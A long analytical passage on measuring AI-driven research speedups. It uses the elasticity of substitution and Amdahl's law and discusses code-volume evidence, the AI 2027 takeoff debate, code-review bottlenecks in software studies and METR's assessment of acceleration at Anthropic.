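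The fifty hypotheses must also differ from each other. The agents' methods for reducing sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study were too similar. If the hypotheses are all versions of one idea, they will probably be true or false together, and testing all fifty is little better than testing one.

Running more experiments could make up for some poor choices of experiment, which even experts make much of the time. *When Decades Become Days*, from the blog Second Thoughts, describes choosing AI experiments as hit-and-miss, although some staff at the big labs have especially good "research taste", meaning more of their experiments pay off.

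### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is zero, every finished result needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more a team gains by doing more of the work that automation has made faster.

Divide a project into labeling and everything else, and measure the amount of each relative to what the team did before automation, so that both q_n (labels) and q_o (other work) start at 1. A standard formula for total output is:

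Y = [βq_n^ρ + (1 − β)q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here β is labeling's old share of the time, the same quantity as f in Amdahl's law. Now let labeling become g times faster, and suppose the team divides its unchanged working hours so as to get the most output. The best ratio of labels to other work then rises by a factor of g^σ. Substituting this into the formula gives the *researcher uplift*, U, which is new output divided by old output for the same hours:

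U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and U = 1/((1 − β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's law with β for f and g for s. When σ = 1, the last exponent would divide by zero, but U approaches g^β as σ approaches 1.

The 100-hour example had β = 0.25 and g = 100, and the team labeled 250 features by hand. The same assumptions give very different results depending on σ:

| σ | Researcher uplift (U) | Share of time spent on labeling afterwards | Labels per 100 hours |
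|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 3% | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 25% | 25,000 |
| 2 | 25.75 | 97% | 97,000 |

When σ is below 1, the overall speedup has a ceiling no matter how fast labeling becomes. The ceiling is 1.33 at σ = 0 and 1.78 at σ = 0.5. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling, so a team with a fast labeler would still benefit from a faster one.

The last row can't be right for interpretability. At σ = 2, the team spends 97 of its 100 hours labeling and three on everything else. Under the formula, even a team that only labeled, with no hypotheses, tests or write-up, would produce 25 times its old output. Because labels alone aren't research, σ between labeling and the rest of the work is probably not above 1.

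The elasticity of substitution between stages, σ, is probably above zero. For example, searching Choi and colleagues' neuron labels for the causes of a model's failures replaced some of the work of guessing where to look. But more labels don't help anyone write a paper, so using a single σ for all the other stages hides differences between them.

Nobody has measured σ for interpretability, and economic models of AI research tend to assume its value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets it between 0 and 1 for research tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which σ is below 1, so tasks still done by slowly improving human labor hold back growth. The same review cites another model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The fourth premise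 fails in that case because automation speeds up the slow tasks.

### Eight times as much code

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR tries to estimate how much AI has increased research output without an estimate of σ. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that new code is as good as old code. If σ = 1, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

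Kwa's more surprising finding is that the answer hardly changes with σ. He works backwards from the rise in code, M, to the coding speedup that would have produced it, using M = g^σ/U^(σ−1):

| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
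| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would need coding to become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to produce that much code. The two effects almost cancel when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

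If coding can't substitute for other work at all (σ = 0), researchers need a fixed amount of code for each unit of other work. Other work used to take half their hours, so even if coding took no time, they could only double that work and would need only twice as much code. By this reasoning, an eightfold rise in code rules out the strict form of Amdahl's law for coding at Anthropic. Kwa goes further and puts σ at 0.5 or more, because he finds it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it.

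The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding before the speedup than to σ. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% would give 4.3, compared with 2.8 at 50%. He also points out that if AI made the non-coding work 1.3 times faster as well, the 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

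Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When he models the two separately, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. He says that the assumptions and conclusion are his opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that only Claude has checked his math.

### Output that adds little

The calculation's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa considers three ways this could bring researcher uplift below 2.

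AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

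Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. At METR, examples include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably expects it to be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, but counting it as 25 hours of output would greatly exaggerate its value.

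The third problem is that people may divide their time badly. Coding with AI can be fun, and developers can misjudge how much it helps them. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa thinks this was partly because they were inexperienced with AI, and that people at Anthropic are not, but he can believe that people there now spend more time coding because they enjoy it.

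Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who commented on a draft, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. At σ = 1, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6 if coding previously took up half the total time.

Rush's correction also removes most of the evidence about σ. With an eightfold increase, σ = 0.3 requires coding to be 114 times faster, which is hard to believe. With a 2.5-fold increase, it requires coding to be only about five times faster. If three quarters of the new lines added nothing, the real increase would be twofold, the most that strict non-substitution allows. A large increase in lines of code therefore doesn't show whether code is replacing other work or much of it is unnecessary.

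The same problem is more extreme for feature labels. Suppose a team used to label 250 features per project by hand, and now runs a tool 100 times as fast that labels all 16,384 features of an SAE by default, though the researchers use only 300 of the labels. Counting every label, output per project has risen about 66-fold, which would suggest a σ of about 0.9 and an uplift of 2.6. Counting only the labels they use, σ is about 0.04 and the uplift is 1.34, almost exactly what Amdahl's law gives.

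To estimate σ, a lab would therefore have to count the labels that affected a decision or a finding. It could also compare how researchers divided their time before and after they got the tool, as Kwa suggests for coding. If labeling's share of their time fell sharply, and they are using their time well, σ is probably well below 1.

Surveys can measure gains in speed and value separately. METR (2026) asked people who use AI at work about both "speed" uplift and "value" uplift, where value uplift depends on what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents still have to judge the value themselves, but an extra label or line of code doesn't automatically count as progress.

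### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The largest published speedup estimates depend on fast stages making up for slow ones, or on no stage staying slow. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year. In the supporting *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much faster AI software would improve at each milestone than if people worked without AI. Progress would be 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a still better "superintelligent" researcher, and 2,000 times with a full superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the model and acknowledge that the original relied heavily on intuition.

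The first of these multipliers already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments, analyze results and decide what to do next. If coding had taken half the time, strict Amdahl's law would give a speedup of about 2. The forecast of 5 is higher because it assumes that abundant coding labor can partly make up for scarce computing power:

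| What the extra coding labor makes possible | Guessed effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the computing power to one urgent project, because its next experiment is soon ready | 1.5–3× |
| Redesigning projects around smaller experiments | 1.2–2× |
| Finding bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early | 1.2–2× |
| Testing more variables and ruling out more alternative explanations in each experiment | 1.1–1.5× |
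| Blind spots shared by identical copies of the coder | 0.8–1× |

These combine to about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. The numbers are guesses, but the table shows how substitution could happen. For example, an interpretability agent that finds a misaligned token before an experiment runs saves a person from checking a false result later.

Steve Newman objected in the forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such large multipliers require almost every part of the work to get faster. AI development also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI helps little with ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the old time, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 100-fold.

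Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They ask readers to imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two. But progress could still more than double, because the experiments would be better. In effect, they multiply the number of experiments by the value of each one, and Amdahl's law limits only the number. If choosing took no time, researchers could run twice as many experiments, and if each were three times as informative, progress would be six times as fast.

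Newman replied that AI development isn't simply a product of two factors, so excellence in one activity won't make up for every weakness elsewhere. He also expected AI to become good at running experiments well before it became good at choosing them. A lab would then have an "army of very fast poor-experiment-choosers", the opposite of the imagined AI, and might still need people to choose the experiments.

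In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that Newman had misunderstood the later milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least about as good as the best people at everything that would otherwise hold up the work, and 30 times faster. Even if it only matched the quality of people's work on Newman's ten difficult activities, it would do them 30 times faster, so the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. For comparison, he imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. He would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast, even though it also involves many different activities. Any real limit on AI research would therefore have to come from something outside the researchers, such as computing power.

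Newman largely accepted this. The disagreement then moved to how long it would take to build an AI with no serious weaknesses, and to what extent better research could make up for limited computing power. Greenblatt himself thought the forecast's multipliers were too high.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing power. The normal company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. The slow company has 800 researchers of median quality and a week, and the post's guess is that the normal company would match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. The automated company has 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best and the equivalent of 50 years. The post argues that if the slow company loses so much, the automated one should gain a similar amount, at least tenfold.

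But gains and losses aren't symmetrical when σ is below 1. In the post's example, giving a wheat field 100 times less water ruins the harvest, while giving it 100 times more barely helps. In the elasticity formula with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a team with 100 times as many labels and the same amount of other work produces 1.33 times as much. With a hundredth of the labels, it produces 26 times less. According to the post, this asymmetry probably doesn't matter much for AI research, because the field has kept advancing while its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold. One commenter objected that the real constraint might be the number of experiments near the largest scale, which has not grown in the same way.

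Computing power is less of a constraint in interpretability, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the areas that don't need costly experiments. Choosing better experiments could matter more. They asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about 6 times faster, including a factor of about 3 from choosing better experiments. If an interpretability team improved its choices that much, it could learn about three times as much from the same number of 100-hour projects, without any stage getting faster.

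The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations were much better at running experiments than at deciding what to do with the results. Labs with agents like these can expect more experiments per month, but they can't yet count on better-chosen experiments to offset the time people spend checking.

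## Measured shifts from production to review in software and science

To find out whether automation has shifted an interpretability team's time from producing results to checking them, someone would have to time each stage before and after the team got its tools. Bai and colleagues timed reviews of finished studies, and Kim and colleagues timed judgments about labels, but neither group tracked a team as it adopted automation. The nearest before-and-after data come from software companies, which keep records of who wrote and reviewed each code change. Surveys of scientists cover work closer to interpretability research but rely mostly on people's own estimates.

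### A company that doubled its output

A *pull request* (PR) is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the developers merge it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 PRs by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged PRs per engineer within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

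The average active developer wrote 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, and adjusted for how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while coworkers who don't use it go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.1, or a 1.36-fold increase.

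The study's main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and took about nine months to double, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller PRs. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the added code.

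Review changed more than the PR counts suggest:

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| PRs that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| PRs on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| PRs that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| PRs that merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total number of PRs rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month and approved without comment about twice as many as before.

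The number of PRs with a reviewer's comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had kept the share of PRs with comments at 39%, and reviewers had commented on no more PRs than they did, total output could also have risen only about 1.7-fold. Because there were about 1.5 times as many active developers, output per developer would then have risen by about an eighth instead of doubling. The true increase would probably have been larger, because reviewers could have spent less time on quick approvals and more on comments.

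AI-written PRs also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision than the other PRs, so extra rework probably didn't cause the delay.

Among PRs that received reviewer comments, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all PRs, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because the company merged a growing share of them without detailed human review.

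The data therefore show a bottleneck in human review, but the company still doubled its output because it reviewed less. An interpretability lab could speed up in the same way by publishing findings that nobody has checked closely.

The company's code may have stayed about as reliable as before. *Reverts*, PRs that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total, though they miss any defect that nobody has noticed yet. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. But bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs in the same analysis, and the records don't show whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of PRs that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

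### More code than releases

In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures apply to the same developers, coding activity per release rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level (2.8/1.3).

A slow stage after coding doesn't fully explain this gap. If every release needed a fixed amount of code and developers waited for reviewers to catch up, coding activity and releases would rise together. There are at least three possibilities for where the additional code goes.

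Some of the code may be waiting for review, testing or a decision about what to release. Some may be in larger releases, since a team can add more features to each release without releasing more often. The rest may have little value because it is needlessly verbose or belongs to abandoned experiments.

The flat downloads are some evidence that releases didn't get much better, but an improved program may not attract new users. In He and colleagues' study, pull requests grew longer without changing more files, which could mean more substance or wordier code.

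A team could distinguish these explanations by counting unreleased changes and looking at what each release contains. Hiring more reviewers would help only if good changes are waiting for review. Similarly, an interpretability lab with thousands of new labels but only slightly more papers should check whether good labels are waiting to be verified before concluding that verification is the bottleneck.

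### How developers describe the change

In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about what makes AI-written code hard to review, which company records don't show. One of them, a software architect and chief technology officer, estimated that reviewing the code from a single AI run takes three to four times as long as generating it. This estimate compares review time with generation time, so it doesn't measure how much AI has changed review time.

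The same person estimated that two thirds of the time goes into refining the specification, the description of what the AI should build. If both estimates describe the same work, and the remaining third is all generation and review, then generation takes 7% to 8% of the time and review about 26%. Making generation instantaneous would speed up the work by less than 10%.

Several interviewees described code that looked correct but was hard to judge in context. One interviewee could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they had been put there. Tests don't catch this problem, because the code does what it should.

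The teams responded by moving some checks out of human review. They wrote down conventions for the AI to follow and had software reject code that broke them. One senior engineer's rule was that any constraint worth having should be enforced automatically. People still had to judge whether a design made sense and whether others could maintain it.

Stolze and Strässle chose the five participants from respondents to a survey of one institution's computer science alumni, and a single researcher analyzed the interviews. The study's descriptions of how review changes are useful, but one person's ratio isn't a reliable estimate for other teams.

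### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, asked scientists in the US and UK about their work with AI. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

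Among those who saved time, almost 90% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it still saves 5.25 hours. For a 40-hour week, this lowers the speedup from 1.21 to 1.15.

These are respondents' own estimates, and Hall notes that the online panels used for recruitment may have included too many frequent AI users. The backlog is hard to interpret because the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI. A scientist's list of untested ideas may grow every year anyway, and a longer list does no harm if the good ideas still get tested. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. About half of respondents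 said AI encouraged them to take on safer projects, so the new hypotheses might be less ambitious.

Usage logs depend less on memory than self-reports do. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. The logs don't record checks made outside ChatGPT, such as reading a paper or running an experiment, so the one-third figure isn't an estimate of how many answers the scientists checked.

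### What carries over to interpretability

Much of the backlog in the survey comes from physical work. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A biologist may need months in a laboratory to test 50 predictions about proteins, whereas an interpretability researcher can test 50 predictions about a model by running code. Each run takes little time compared with the 2.2 hours that Bai and colleagues' experts took to review a study.

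Codreanu drew a distinction similar to Gamble's, saying that computational fields can take an idea from hypothesis to test without leaving the computer. But Gamble adds that a lack of computing power or good benchmarks can still limit these fields, and that researchers in every field must take an active part in checking AI outputs. In interpretability, a backlog is therefore more likely to form after the experiments, when someone has to decide what the results mean.

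Software is also cheap to rerun, but it has better ways of exposing mistakes:

| | Software | Laboratory science | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can expose a mistake | Tests, crashes and complaints from users | Failed replications, or products that don't work | Failed predictions or replications, if anyone tries them |
| Cost of repeating the work | Usually low | Often high | Usually low |
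| What is hard to automate | Judging whether the design makes sense | Physical experiments and interpretation | Judging what a result shows |

If a bad code change stops customers from logging in, the company will probably find out the same day. But nothing crashes when a feature has the wrong label, so researchers who rely on that label may never find out.

A low revert rate is reassuring only if people notice bad changes and undo them. The closest equivalents in interpretability are corrections and retractions. A lab could have very few of these either because its findings are sound or because nobody has retested them. If the lab cut its human review as much as the software company did, it couldn't rely on its correction rate to show whether the cut was safe.

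A lab could still replace some human review with AI, but several AI reviewers may offer less varied criticism than the same number of people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticized, but made only about 46% of the panel's specific criticisms.

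AI reviewers also raised points that no human reviewer raised, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct. A lab with one human reviewer would therefore probably benefit from adding an AI reviewer, but would lose some useful criticism if the AI replaced the person.

The automatic rules that the interviewees described could transfer well to interpretability research. For example, a program could check that every ablation in a report has a matching entry in the experiment log, and return the report if any entry is missing. Reviewers would no longer have to look for ablations that nobody ran, but they would still have to decide whether an ablation supports the claim, just as developers still have to decide whether a design makes sense.

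The size of the coding gain may carry over less well to interpretability research. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant. Interpretability researchers often write new code for each project, so their gain might be closer to 44%. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

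A lab with several teams could measure the change directly by giving each team a new tool in a different month. Each team would record its hours for every stage, the number of findings waiting for review, and the share of findings that someone had checked against the underlying evidence. The lab would have to follow the teams for most of a year, since the software developers' gains took about nine months to build up.

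To replace the revert rate, someone would also have to recheck random samples of findings from before and after the change, without knowing which period each came from. If the true error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the lab would need about 200 findings from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Rechecking all 400 would take 20 hours for feature labels, at three minutes each, and 880 hours for whole studies, at 2.2 hours each. One reviewer working 40 hours a week would need 22 weeks to recheck the studies. Most labs could therefore spare the time to check their labels this way, but few could do so for their studies.

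## What claims of large research multipliers measure

A *research multiplier* is a claim that AI makes a researcher or an organization some number of times as productive. A lab could calculate one for interpretability by timing its teams and rechecking their findings. Current multipliers come from other kinds of measurement. In 2026, the figures for Anthropic alone ranged from 1.9 to 52, and they could all be accurate because they have different units.

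### Four units

| Unit | Example from Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | Training code runs about 52 times as fast after a model rewrites it | The rest of the project |
| Volume of output | Engineers merge 8 times as much code | What the extra code is worth |
| People's own estimates | Staff put themselves at about 12 times their productivity without AI | Errors in judging one's own speed, and delays outside one's own work |
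| Pace of the whole organization | Benchmark scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before | The cause of the change, and work that benchmarks don't cover |

The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. According to Tom's Hardware, the model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The figure measures the code's speedup, not the productivity of the researcher who uses it. It also depends on how efficient the original code was, since inefficient code leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic reported the result itself, without an outside audit, days after filing to go public.

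Suppose the same speedup applied to training an SAE, which had taken twelve hours overnight and half an hour of a researcher's attention. Training would finish in 14 minutes, but the researcher would still spend half an hour on it. If the researcher would have been asleep during the original run anyway, the project might not finish any sooner.

The eightfold rise in merged code measures volume, and Kwa had to make several assumptions about value to estimate research output from it.

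People's own estimates are harder to interpret because the meaning of "12 times as productive" is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The company would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one where nobody has AI but every technical employee gets four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Someone answering a quick poll may mean something much weaker, such as that a typical coding task takes a quarter of the time.

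### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of a whole organization's pace. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys and records of spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 people, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

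The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

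METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

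Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, not by working alone. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes a researcher who attributed some promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." If that account is right, easy experiments have already replaced some of the work of choosing hypotheses carefully, which counts against the premise that research stages can't substitute for each other.

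Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% guess. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

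Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also said AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

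### How firm the 1.9 is

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate from public evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Rodriguez reports METR's explanation that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests.

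The philosopher Toby Ord also reaches 1.4, using a different argument. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would normally bring a one-time jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, the remaining trend is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, but readers can't use redacted evidence to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

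The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The AECI also covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and messier work might not have sped up as much. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the models' practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

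Small differences near 2 matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both "less than 2" and "about 2" accurately describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions.

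METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since written in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed that threshold.

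### Twelve times for the staff, 1.9 times for the company

Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile the staff's estimate with METR's measurement. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that both figures are right, and that AI made one part of the company's work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest. Solving the formula for the time share gives:

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s) = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 0.52

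AI would have accelerated about 52% of the work, or between 36% and 70% across METR's confidence interval. The 52% figure is unrelated to the 52-fold coding result.

This reading oddly implies that better models would hardly matter unless they also sped up the 48% of the work still done at the old speed. Even infinitely fast AI in the rest of the work could raise the overall speedup only from 1.9 to 2.07. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff had estimated about half as large a gain a few months earlier, with an older model. That increase, from 6 to 12, would have raised the overall speedup only from 1.76 to 1.9.

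The illustration also doesn't fit what the staff estimated. They compared their productivity at their own jobs with what it would be without AI, and didn't limit the answer to tasks where AI helps. For the illustration to apply, the slow 48% would have to be something they left out, such as waiting for experiments to run.

Timing could explain part of the gap. The 12-fold estimate is for October 2026 and applies to people using Anthropic's most capable internal model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year in which they mostly had weaker models. Work done with the newest model may not have affected any benchmark score yet. The people using that model may also get more out of AI than the rest of the company does.

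Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks the two figures may agree even if AI speeds up everything researchers do. Her argument has four steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute doesn't grow any faster, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
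2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments.
3. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labor still, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The third step uses the elasticity formula with σ = 1, which lets labor partly replace experiments, whereas strict Amdahl's law sets σ to zero. In Cotra's account, the gap comes from limited computing power and from ideas getting harder to find, so it can exist even if the company has no stage where people still work at the old speed.

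In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. Faster researchers can use more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more. METR's confident statement about compute concerned training, not experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

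Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that multiplies labor to the power of 0.55 by research compute to the power of 0.45. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and research compute stays on its old path, labor has to be about 5.3 times as productive. If research compute rises in step with labor, labor only has to be 2.5 times as productive. The more of the gain comes from compute, the less likely it is that staff are 12 times as productive.

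### No clear sign of a ceiling

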